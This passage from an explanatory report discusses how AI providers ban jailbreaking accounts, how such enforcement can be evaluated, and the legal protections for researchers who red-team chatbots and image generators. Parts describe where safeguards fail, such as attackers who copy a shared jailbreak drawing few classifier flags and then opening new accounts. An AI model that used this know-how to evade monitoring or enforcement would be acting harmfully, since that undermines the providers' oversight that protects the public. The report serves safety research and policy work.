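- A novice wants a fixed number of answers per day and gains nothing from more.

The assumption about time does not account for users' fear of the police. A novice who has shown identity documents may give up after his first ban because he expects the police to visit, even if he has months to spare. Bans may therefore prevent more harm than the model shows.

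The independence assumption is more troubling, because attackers share jailbreaks. Most of the 40 flags in the invented example come from developing the attack, and someone who copies the finished version skips that stage. If he sends 90 queries and the classifier flags 1% of them, he can expect about one flag and will almost certainly keep his account. Bans mainly slow down the first person to find a method, so a company can't assume the same delay for everyone who uses it later.

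Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to account for jailbreak sharing. A universal jailbreak appears at a chosen moment, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, risk takes three months to pass the company's limit. The company has promised to fix such problems or restrict access within one month, so it has time to act. Other settings could give much less warning, and they call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The method also suits some harms poorly, such as those that take only a few answers, because a ban after the fifth flag doesn't stop an attacker who got what he needed from his second query.

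### Ways to measure bans without losing the testers

A provider that wants real enforcement data from protected testers has four main options.

| Design | What it measures well | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Record each ban without carrying it out | Queries and time until each would-be ban, alongside jailbreaking effort | The tester keeps an account that an attacker would have lost |
| Carry out the ban later | Reviewers' actual decisions and when they made them | The tester goes on learning between the decision and the ban |
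| Ban the tester, then restore the account | The interruption, and whether the ban really shuts her out | She knows she will get the account back |
| Leave a few testers unprotected, with the provider's consent | The full system, including how often it stops an attack in time | Few results, and each ban may end a tester's work |

Recording bans takes the least work, and providers already collect much of the data. In Anthropic's bounty program, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries as red-teaming only if they came from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifier, to exclude people who might be using the program for something else. Under the invented five-flag rule, a user just above that threshold would be banned about once every 100 queries. Anthropic's 2025 plan to run its monitoring classifiers on bounty traffic would have added evidence about attackers whom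 the real-time filters missed.

What should happen to the account after a recorded ban is harder to decide. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that accounts the company considers higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, and that the company's monitoring looks at more context for high-risk users. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, also from OpenAI, confirms that the model was trained to adjust its refusals this way. A user's record can therefore change how his requests are filtered, so filtering and enforcement are less separate than an on/off switch for each would suggest.

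If an exemption also stops OpenAI from rating the tester's account as risky, she faces weaker filters than an attacker who has already aroused suspicion. If OpenAI keeps rating her account and the rating rises for weeks, she may face stricter filters than an attacker who has just opened a new account. One solution is for OpenAI to keep rating her account but reset the rating at each recorded ban. This works only to the extent that OpenAI would fail to connect a banned user with his next account.

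A log of automatic decisions also leaves out human review. Delaying the bans solves this, because reviewers handle the cases as usual and the provider acts on their decisions when the study ends. The provider should record when the decision to ban the tester is made and count her successes before and after it separately, since a ban might have stopped a real attacker from finding the later jailbreaks.

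A provider can make a study include a real interruption by banning testers and later restoring their accounts. If the ban evaluation found that an attacker needs three days to replace a banned account, the provider can restore access after three days, and the study will take about as long as a real attack. The provider and testers need to agree to this in advance, for example through a safe harbor that covers accounts. The ordinary appeals process is much less dependable. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine or ten appeals.

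An unprotected group gives the most direct evidence, but it has to be small, and a small group can show that enforcement often fails but not that it almost always works. Suppose a provider exempts 20 testers and leaves five exposed, and all five lose their accounts before they find a jailbreak. A system that stops only 55% of attackers would produce that result about one time in 20. If 20 testers were exposed, a system would have to stop 86% of attackers to ban them all that often, but the study might then lose most of the people who were supposed to find jailbreaks.

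OpenAI tried something close to this with ChatGPT agent. It sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process. Every tester active in that period ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff then reviewed and banned the accounts. This is a good result because it covers every step from detection to ban. But OpenAI didn't publish the number of accounts or how long each ban took, and it didn't say whether the reviewers knew the accounts belonged to testers. Red-teamers also tend to send many attacks in a short time, so the test doesn't show whether the same process would catch someone who asks two careful questions a week.

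Any design with human reviewers has the problem that they may recognize testers' accounts. All participants in a jailbreak contest work on the same questions, so a reviewer who has seen three of their accounts will easily spot the fourth. The reviewer may let it pass because they know it's harmless, or ban it at once because they know what it's for, and the result is misleading either way. The provider can give the list of testers to a few people outside the review team and have them step in only after the reviewer has decided. It can also vary the questions between testers.

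The filters may learn to recognize testers too. Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This suggests that retraining can fix jailbreaks quickly, but both halves came from the same program, so the improvement may be smaller against people with different habits. The share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that were flagged also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%. If a provider retrains its filters on a tester's attacks while she is still testing, she will probably collect more flags and more would-be bans than a newcomer with an unfamiliar method.

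Clymer and colleagues therefore let the company train on testers' attacks only through its routine patching of jailbreaks, which a real attacker would also face. The hypothetical company updates its filters every 24 hours. A tester with a working jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next update, but a novice would use only about three answers in that time. During the evaluation, the company therefore also updates its filters after every three successful requests.

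### Published figures on bans

Companies have published very few figures that could replace the invented ones. The largest totals come from Anthropic, whose *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The company reported 1.45 million for the second half and, in its July 2026 update, 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, more than 16 times as many as a year earlier.

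These totals don't show how well the company catches jailbreakers. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations, sign-ups from unsupported countries and breaches of the terms of service as reasons for a ban, and the totals combine them all. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or a campaign against sign-ups from unsupported countries. To calculate a detection rate, a researcher would also need to know how many attackers kept their accounts.

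Other reports show that bans happen but not how quickly. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but some users had already received step-by-step instructions.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers to stop a new jailbreak within one to 10 days. It also expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to 10. Both figures concern filters, and neither measures how long a particular attacker keeps an account.

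Outside evaluators have also paid more attention to filters. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the research organization GovAI, finds that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends that companies report on safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model.

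How quickly a company bans an account matters because a jailbreak can take only minutes or hours to develop. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team at the UK AI Security Institute needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than seven hours for the second. He called time "a pretty rough metric", and he didn't discuss bans. If a company takes a day to ban an account, an attacker as fast as his team would have a working jailbreak for either model before losing access. The ban could still interrupt a weapons project that needs weeks of answers, but the attacker would already have a method to use on his next account.

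## Checking what provider rules and the law permit

Before sending any queries, a researcher needs to know whether the provider's terms forbid the attack and who can authorize it. If she gets permission, she also has to check whether it protects her from lawsuits, account bans or both. Some risks remain whatever the provider agrees to, because a company can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or make illegal content legal.

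| Risk to the researcher | Who can remove it | How far the provider's permission helps |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the account | The provider, plus any reseller she buys access from | Fully, if it covers bans and the enforcement team knows about it |
| A lawsuit by the provider | The provider | Fully, if it promises not to sue |
| A lawsuit by someone else, such as a person whose data she exposed | That person | A little, since the provider can confirm that she acted in good faith |
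| Prosecution for unauthorized access to a computer | Prosecutors or lawmakers | A lot, because the crime depends on a lack of permission |
| Prosecution for producing illegal content | Lawmakers, or an official they empower | Hardly at all |

### Anthropic's rules

As of late November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy bars jailbreaking only "without prior authorization", but it doesn't specify who at the company can give that authorization or in what form. An informal email from an Anthropic engineer might not be enough. Researchers are safer with written permission that comes from someone entitled to give it and lists the accounts, models, dates and subjects involved.

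Only Anthropic can give this permission. The policy also applies to people who use Claude through a cloud provider, an authorized reseller or another company's product, and those companies may have their own rules too. A university ethics board can approve her study design, but it can't waive Anthropic's terms.

A researcher's permission to jailbreak may not cover everything her study involves. Anthropic separately bars using Claude to design chemical or biological weapons, and it lists no exception in that rule for authorized testing. She also needs authorization to train an automatic grader on the answers she collects. She may also want several accounts, perhaps to compare a new user with one the filters have already flagged. But Anthropic forbids creating multiple accounts to avoid detection or get around guardrails, and it doesn't allow banned users to return through a different account.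 Neither rule mentions prior authorization, so she should ask for written permission on both points.

Anthropic's policy allows security research if the system's owner has authorized it or if it is part of an official bug bounty program. This exception is less useful to her than it looks, because it applies to the rules against using Claude to break into computers and not to the ban on jailbreaking, which is in another part of the policy.

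Anthropic also promises not to sue people who look for technical flaws in its websites and apps. This legal safe harbor, set out in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (last updated in February 2025), excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of the model's responses. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate address, but nothing in the policy gives a researcher permission to look for them or stops Anthropic from treating her report as evidence of a violation.

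Even conventional security researchers get limited protection. Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether someone has made a good-faith effort, and its safe harbor covers legal action but doesn't mention account bans. Some flaws are also hard to classify. In Anthropic's first red-teaming program, a bug let some text through after a classifier raised a flag. This was an ordinary software fault, but a tester could find it only by attacking the model. Anthropic invites researchers who aren't sure whether the policy covers their work to ask beforehand, and anyone planning to look for faults like this one should do so.

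### Rules at other providers

Anthropic's restrictions are typical of the industry. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney had terms prohibiting much of the work that safety researchers publish, including jailbreaks. Several of these companies ran bug bounties or offered safe harbors, but mostly for traditional security problems such as unauthorized account access.

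OpenAI went further than the others. After reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but still found it unclear which activities were protected. A graduate student could reasonably argue that her jailbreak study qualified, but a researcher with no academic post would have had a weaker case even if she ran the same tests.

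Meta, like Anthropic, reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. This matters most when a finding embarrasses the company, because the company is then judging its own critic. Researchers who lost an account also had trouble learning why. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic now publishes figures on appeals, so the survey is out of date on that point.

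A year later, little had changed. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the same researchers, concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. It noted that company policies didn't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. Many of the companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave safety researchers concrete protection.

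A researcher needs to read the current terms for the exact product she plans to test and save a dated copy. A survey can't show what a provider's terms allow today, and the 2024 survey didn't include xAI. Terms can also change during a study. Midjourney, for instance, added threats of suspension and legal action to its terms to deter research into whether its images infringed copyright.

Researchers can avoid account bans by testing open-weight models on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason Meta's Llama models are popular in red-teaming research. But Meta's license still has conditions, and testing a downloaded model can't replace testing the complete product.

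### Suspended researchers

Companies have suspended accounts during research, though the public evidence is limited. Longpre and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, this had happened at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many people lost accounts, what they were testing, or whether the companies knew it was research.

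The one case they describe is that of Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper. He and Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the tests without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions soon came to hundreds of dollars, and opening new accounts was difficult because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. This case is stronger evidence than the anonymous ones because Southen is named and describes his own experience. However, it gives only his side, and it concerns copyright rather than a filter against dangerous information.

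The best-confirmed bans of jailbreak testers come from OpenAI's own enforcement test of ChatGPT agent, and those testers were working for OpenAI. The Stanford HAI brief, a summary of the 2024 paper, repeats the claim that companies suspend researchers who report flaws but describes no new cases.

These reports don't show how likely a ban is. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its usage policy, and researchers have published many attacks on its models. But a count of suspensions would miss everyone who avoided the work for fear of losing an account. Longpre's team drew on informal discussions with colleagues and notes that this sample leaves out people who were deterred entirely.

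The colleagues who carried on described changing their work to lower the risk. Some chose milder subjects, or tested text when images would have been more alarming. Others shared results only with people they knew well. An account ban can also stop a researcher's other projects if she uses the same account for them. She can reduce this risk by running the jailbreak study on a separate account that the provider has approved, so that she isn't using it to hide.

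### The US computer-crime statute

A provider can bring a contract claim against someone who breaches its terms. In the US, it might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The act covers people who access a computer without authorization or who exceed the access they have. It also carries criminal penalties, so the same conduct can lead to a lawsuit, a prosecution or both.

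An ordinary jailbreak probably doesn't meet this definition. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police officer who had searched a license-plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose, and the Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access. A person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. A jailbreak researcher seems to be in a similar position, because she has a valid account and uses the same text box as every other customer, but for a purpose the provider forbids.

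The provider could answer that its filters are barriers and that she bypassed them to reach something off limits. It could also argue that its terms define what she may access, since the Court left open whether contractual limits count. Longpre and colleagues accept that applying the CFAA to attacks on AI models is legally complicated. They warn that the risk is real because companies have used the act against security researchers, but their examples come from conventional computer security.

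The closest case they mention involving a chatbot is OpenAI's dispute with the New York Times, which had sued it for copyright infringement. When OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, it alleged that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. This shows that an AI company may describe adversarial prompting as hacking when it has something to gain. It shows little about how OpenAI would treat an academic, because the company was defending itself against a wealthy opponent.

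A ban weakens the researcher's legal position. While her account is open, the provider is at least allowing her to use the service. If it closes the account and she returns under another name, the provider can argue much more convincingly that she has no authorization at all. She should stop testing when she receives a ban, even if she believes it was a mistake, and appeal through a channel outside the product.

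Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has said that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Under the policy's definition, quoted by Longpre and colleagues, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety.

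A jailbreak study can easily meet the conditions about harm and purpose, but it is less clear whether a jailbreak counts as a security flaw. A bug that exposes other users' conversations clearly does. A tester who persuades a model to explain something it should have refused to explain has made the product misbehave, but she has not necessarily broken into anything. Longpre and colleagues widened the department's definition in their own proposal to cover safety research.

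The bug bounty platform HackerOne noticed the same gap and urged the department to explain how the policy applies to AI, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne has since asked companies to make their own promises to AI researchers.

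Even where the policy clearly applies, it offers limited protection. It guides only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue and a state can still apply its own computer-crime law. The department could also withdraw it without asking Congress. For most jailbreak researchers in the US, prosecution under the CFAA is still a remote risk compared with losing an account. But a cautious university lawyer may refuse to approve a study because of that risk, and written authorization from the provider greatly eases the concern.

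### The failed copyright exemption

US copyright law raises a similar problem. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. AI software may be copyrighted, and a provider might argue that its login system or filters control access to it. Some violations committed for profit are crimes. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions, and it has granted one for security research.

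In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on AI bias. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the exemption would have let researchers circumvent access controls on generative AI platforms and share their findings and methods. Supporters later argued for covering "trustworthiness" research more broadly, including tests for sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs.

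The supporters mainly argued that legal uncertainty discouraged useful work. In August 2024, the Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group that lobbies for clearer protection of security research, told the Copyright Office that the large number of signatories to an open letter calling for legal protection showed wide concern and a high likelihood of a chilling effect. This evidence was mostly about researchers' fears. Fear can stop a study even if the law would allow it, but it doesn't prove that Section 1201 is the cause.

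Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption request in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full that October. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the central reason, which was that the harms supporters described came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from Section 1201. Perlmutter agreed that trustworthy AI was important but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these requests, had made a different recommendation.

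Perlmutter's reasoning fits the problem jailbreak researchers face in practice. A copyright exemption would have protected them from one type of claim, but a provider could still have banned them for breaking its terms.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning behind the refusal good news, because the office had clarified that common AI research techniques alone do not violate Section 1201. If typing adversarial prompts isn't circumvention, researchers don't need an exemption for it. But a researcher who also defeats a login or breaks into the provider's software to study a filter can't rely on this clarification. If the office keeps to its three-year cycle, supporters can request the exemption again in 2027.

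### The EU Code of Practice

In Europe, AI companies can commit to leaving certain testers alone. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with parts of the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models on the market, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to do this for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

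The companies also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. This addresses lawsuits and account bans together. The protection depends on five conditions:

- Evaluators don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission.
- They don't intentionally access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
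- They don't intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security.
- They don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Publishing on an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat.
- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. The company can't use that procedure to delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

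A jailbreak study of the intact product can meet all of these conditions if the researcher handles dangerous answers carefully. Becoming an evaluator is the larger obstacle. Companies select evaluators from applicants using published criteria, so the promise doesn't cover a researcher who simply opens an account. It also doesn't apply to companies that haven't signed the Code. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains these protections.

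The access terms could also give her a version with few safeguards, which would be no use for a robustness study. She should ask for the version on the market, with its normal filters, and for written confirmation that the ban on retaliation covers the account she uses.

### Content that is illegal to produce

Child sexual abuse material is the hardest case for jailbreak research. A researcher who gets a chatbot to describe a step in making a chemical weapon has to keep dangerous text secure. But if she gets an image generator to produce an abuse image, she may have committed a serious crime as soon as the test succeeds, and saving the image in her logs may be another. The provider's permission doesn't change this.

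She should leave child abuse out of any study that the law doesn't specifically allow. This takes care if she uses someone else's list of forbidden requests, since the list may include prompts on the subject and an automated script would send them all. The provider would also do more than ban her. Anthropic reports any child abuse material it detects to the authorities, including AI-generated material, and also reports activity that helps people produce it.

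But if the subject is left out entirely, nobody tests the filters against this material directly, so nobody can be sure that they work. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". AISI helped to shape a law meant to solve this problem.

#### Authorized testers in the UK

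UK law bans making, possessing and distributing this material, including AI-generated images, even those that depict no real child. In November 2025, the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* stated that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce such material, or ran a significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore couldn't find out when their safeguards had failed or check that a fix had worked.

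Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* addresses this problem by letting a government minister make regulations that give authorized testers a defense against certain criminal charges. The tests must investigate whether someone has made or adapted a technology for creating illegal material, or whether people can use it that way. A study of a public image generator's filters would fit the second purpose.

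The defense can cover much more than images of children. An earlier plan for the bill dealt only with child abuse image generators. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the government had widened the plan to include extreme pornography, intimate images shared or created without consent, and advice on grooming children. The act's list of offenses also includes sending indecent messages over public networks. Chatbots, like image generators, may therefore need authorized testers.

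Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it protects no one until the minister makes regulations, both Houses of Parliament approve them, and the minister then authorizes each tester. No such regulations appear to exist yet. Until they do, a UK researcher who produces illegal material in a test has no defense under this section, however careful she was.

Few independent researchers are likely to qualify even then. AISI expects the government to authorize "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images online, as an example. AISI and the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, planned to consult experts on the detailed conditions, which are meant to prevent leaks, set limits on the tests and protect testers'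 wellbeing.

The arrangement will probably resemble a license. Under the act, the regulations can let the minister attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw the authorization. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The Home Office wanted this last power in case an authorized tester seriously failed to follow the safety rules. Parliament must approve the regulations but won't vote on individual testers, so the government can authorize a new organization quickly.

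Other parts of the act could increase the risk for people without authorization. Section 72 creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying an "image-generator" for child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The section had not come into force by August 2026. The government says it is targeting offenders who optimize AI models for this purpose and won't criminalize AI developers.

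The wording is broader than that, however. An image-generator can be any "thing" made or adapted to create such images or help create them, including "information in electronic form". A saved jailbreak prompt that reliably produced abuse images from a public model might fit the definition. Courts haven't ruled on this. A prosecutor might see no public interest in charging a researcher, but the researcher would be relying on the prosecutor's judgment.

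Her written report could cause a similar problem, because Section 75 will extend an existing offense of possessing a "paedophile manual" to cover guidance on creating abuse images. A detailed account of a successful jailbreak could amount to such guidance. In Scotland, where the act creates a separate version of this offense, a person can defend herself by proving a legitimate reason for possessing the document. The testing defense can cover both the manual and image-generator offenses, so the government evidently expected testers might need protection for their tools and notes as well as the images.

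#### The US position

US researchers have had less help from lawmakers, though a court recently limited one part of the law. Prosecutors accused a man of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic abuse images of children. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), decided on August 25, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the charge of possessing them. It relied on Supreme Court decisions that protect the private possession of obscene material at home and that treat images of imaginary children differently from images of real ones.

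This ruling gives a jailbreak researcher almost no protection. It concerned only the possession charge, and the lower court had refused to dismiss the charges of producing and distributing the images. A researcher testing a commercial image generator would cause a company's computers to produce images and send them to her, which is well outside the private possession the court protected. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* adds that the ruling applies only to images in the home that don't depict a particular child. A university lab isn't a home, and a researcher can't be certain beforehand that a model won't reproduce a real child's face.

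The ruling also binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it may not last. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, points out that the judge who wrote the opinion seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to revisit the earlier decisions. He also argues that the same defense would fail in the UK, which has no comparable constitutional protection.

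US federal law appears to have no equivalent of the UK's authorization scheme for testers, though several people and organizations have asked for one. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a Stanford proposal that Congress let AI companies test their models for this material without fear of prosecution. Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn argued that companies whose products have tens of millions of daily users should have every encouragement to make them safe. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks US states for a safe harbor for good-faith efforts to prevent such material.

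A reasonable argument for keeping any such exception narrow is that offenders would claim to be researchers if the claim alone protected them from prosecution. The UK deals with this by requiring authorization beforehand, which also lets officials set rules for storing and deleting the images. But the government and the companies may end up choosing who checks the safeguards, and an outsider who doubts their results will have no legal way to repeat the tests.

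The PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act, which US Senator John Cornyn introduced in July 2025, would not protect jailbreak researchers. According to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), it would give developers some immunity from lawsuits if they followed a government framework for finding and removing abuse images in their training data. It does not cover criminal charges or attempts to make a finished model produce new abuse images.

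## Designing a safe harbor for attack research

A provider can make two promises to researchers who follow stated rules. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts, or to restore them on appeal. Neither can protect a researcher from prosecutors. Longpre and 22 coauthors proposed both in the 2024 paper that reviewed seven developers' policies, and asked companies to adopt them voluntarily.

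### The 2024 proposal

A company that offers the legal safe harbor promises not to threaten or bring legal action over good-faith research, provided the researcher follows its disclosure policy. This policy sets out which systems people may test and how they should report flaws. The company agrees to treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws, which removes the basis for a hacking claim. It gives up claims under Section 1201 of the Copyright Act for bypassing its technical protections. It also waives any of its terms that would forbid the research, but only for that purpose. If someone else sues the researcher, the company takes steps to make it known that she acted in good faith.

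Under the technical safe harbor, the company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It runs an access program in which independent reviewers promptly assess research proposals, and it gives people with restricted accounts a transparent way to appeal. If it finds that it has penalized good-faith research, it restores the account. It also agrees not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests. In a shorter description of the proposal, Longpre and colleagues also count rate limits as a form of enforcement. A researcher limited to a few messages a day might never finish her study, even though she still has an account.

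"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers and also not to ban them, since the first promise alone would still allow bans. Bans discourage researchers who follow the rules more than attackers who expect to break them, so attackers may learn more about a product's weaknesses than researchers do.

In return, the researcher accepts duties that come mostly from conventional security testing. She tests only the systems the policy covers, reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She doesn't disrupt services, destroy data or spoil the product for other users. If she finds other people's data, she stops testing, reports the problem and deletes her copies. Within these limits, she may investigate any behavior the usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks.

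### Deciding who counts as a researcher

Any researcher can qualify for the legal safe harbor without prior approval. Her protection depends on how she behaved, and if the company sues anyway, she has to justify her conduct in court. She therefore can't be sure she is protected until the dispute is over. Longpre and colleagues took this approach from an earlier proposal for research on social media platforms.

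A company can't wait that long to decide whether to ban an account, so the paper suggests two other methods. In one, a university, government program or nonprofit vets researchers and gives them access through its own API keys. The company can trace each query to that organization, which is responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for independent research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues suggested that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers, could help choose the organizations. They acknowledged that a company might accept very few partners or leave out its critics.

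The other method is for companies that won't share control over access. Such a company publishes its criteria, answers applications by a set date and gives reasons for its decisions. If it suspends a researcher's account, the researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. The company still makes the first decision, but outsiders can see a pattern of unfair refusals and pressure the company over it.

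An appendix to the paper combines the two. Before testing, the researcher registers her name, API key, affiliation, colleagues, timeline and the forbidden topics she plans to ask about. If the company later flags her account and finds no registration, it can simply suspend her. If she has registered, it asks three questions:

- Does the account belong to someone at a recognized academic or research institution?
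- Do the violations match the topics and dates she registered?
- Is there any evidence that she has broken the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a flaw too early?

An account that passes all three tests qualifies for an exemption. The company can still suspend the account over other concerns, but it must then explain why to the researcher's institution. The researcher can appeal, and the company can ask the head of her department whether the institution stands by her work. The paper suggests a deadline of about 30 days.

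Under this procedure, the company checks whether a researcher qualifies only after it flags her account, so she may be weeks into a study before she learns that it doesn't recognize her institution. The company could avoid this by assessing her registration when she submits it.

### The open letter and later proposals

An open letter accompanied the paper's release in March 2024, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed it. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two demands. The first is a legal safe harbor that would "indemnify" good-faith research. To indemnify someone usually means to cover their losses, but the paper's commitments don't include paying a researcher's legal bills. The second is for independent reviewers to assess researchers' applications, which would protect those who follow the rules from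 suspension. As quoted, this demand doesn't include the paper's appeals process.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, one of the letter's co-authors, belonged to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA). In its statement of support, ARVA said it hoped voluntary promises would give companies practice in fixing the harmful flaws reported to them. OpenAI had already widened its safe harbor, but most companies were slower to act. Three months after the letter, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that some companies supported the idea, but several had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them.

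Klyman and colleagues therefore asked Congress to amend a bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, so that its safe harbor for social media research would also cover research on generative AI. They also proposed that the Defense Department's bug bounty for AI models pay for reports of unsafe behavior as well as security flaws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later cited the letter and endorsed a safe harbor like the one security testers have.

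Companies don't need to wait for a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that they can make similar promises by contract, and recommends that these cover both legal liability and account suspensions. The protection would apply only to researchers who disclose flaws responsibly, avoid misusing sensitive information and obey other laws.

#### Flaw reports and a coordination center

Protection from lawsuits and bans doesn't help the public much if researchers have nowhere to send their findings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) covers both protection and reporting. Summarizing its case in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) write that many researchers who find a flaw don't report it, or tell only one developer when it affects several.

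The paper proposes a standard flaw report that identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. For harmful outputs, the researcher should also report how often they occur. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the report to every affected developer, host and app maker, and to government agencies where relevant. The center would also decide how long to wait before informing the public.

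The legal safe harbor in Longpre and Appel's summary is slightly stronger than the 2024 version. A company would not take legal action unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken its rules, so she wouldn't have to prove her good faith first. But the summary doesn't extend this promise to account suspensions.

Longpre and Appel also want companies to accept anonymous reports. This would help someone who tested without permission and is afraid to come forward. However, a jailbreak report may not stay anonymous, because it includes the time of the test and the steps to reproduce it, which the company could use to find the account in its logs.

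One company's safe harbor doesn't cover tests on other companies' systems, which is a problem when a flaw affects several of them. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in one chatbot may want to try it on four other companies' chatbots to see who needs a warning. She needs permission from all five companies or has to let them check for themselves.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a working version of the reporting system, an open-source form that lets a researcher send one report to several developers and coordinators. They consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and compared 12 existing reporting systems, only three of which let people report anonymously. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing reporting options, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The form makes reporting easier but doesn't give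 anyone permission to test.

### HackerOne's safe harbor

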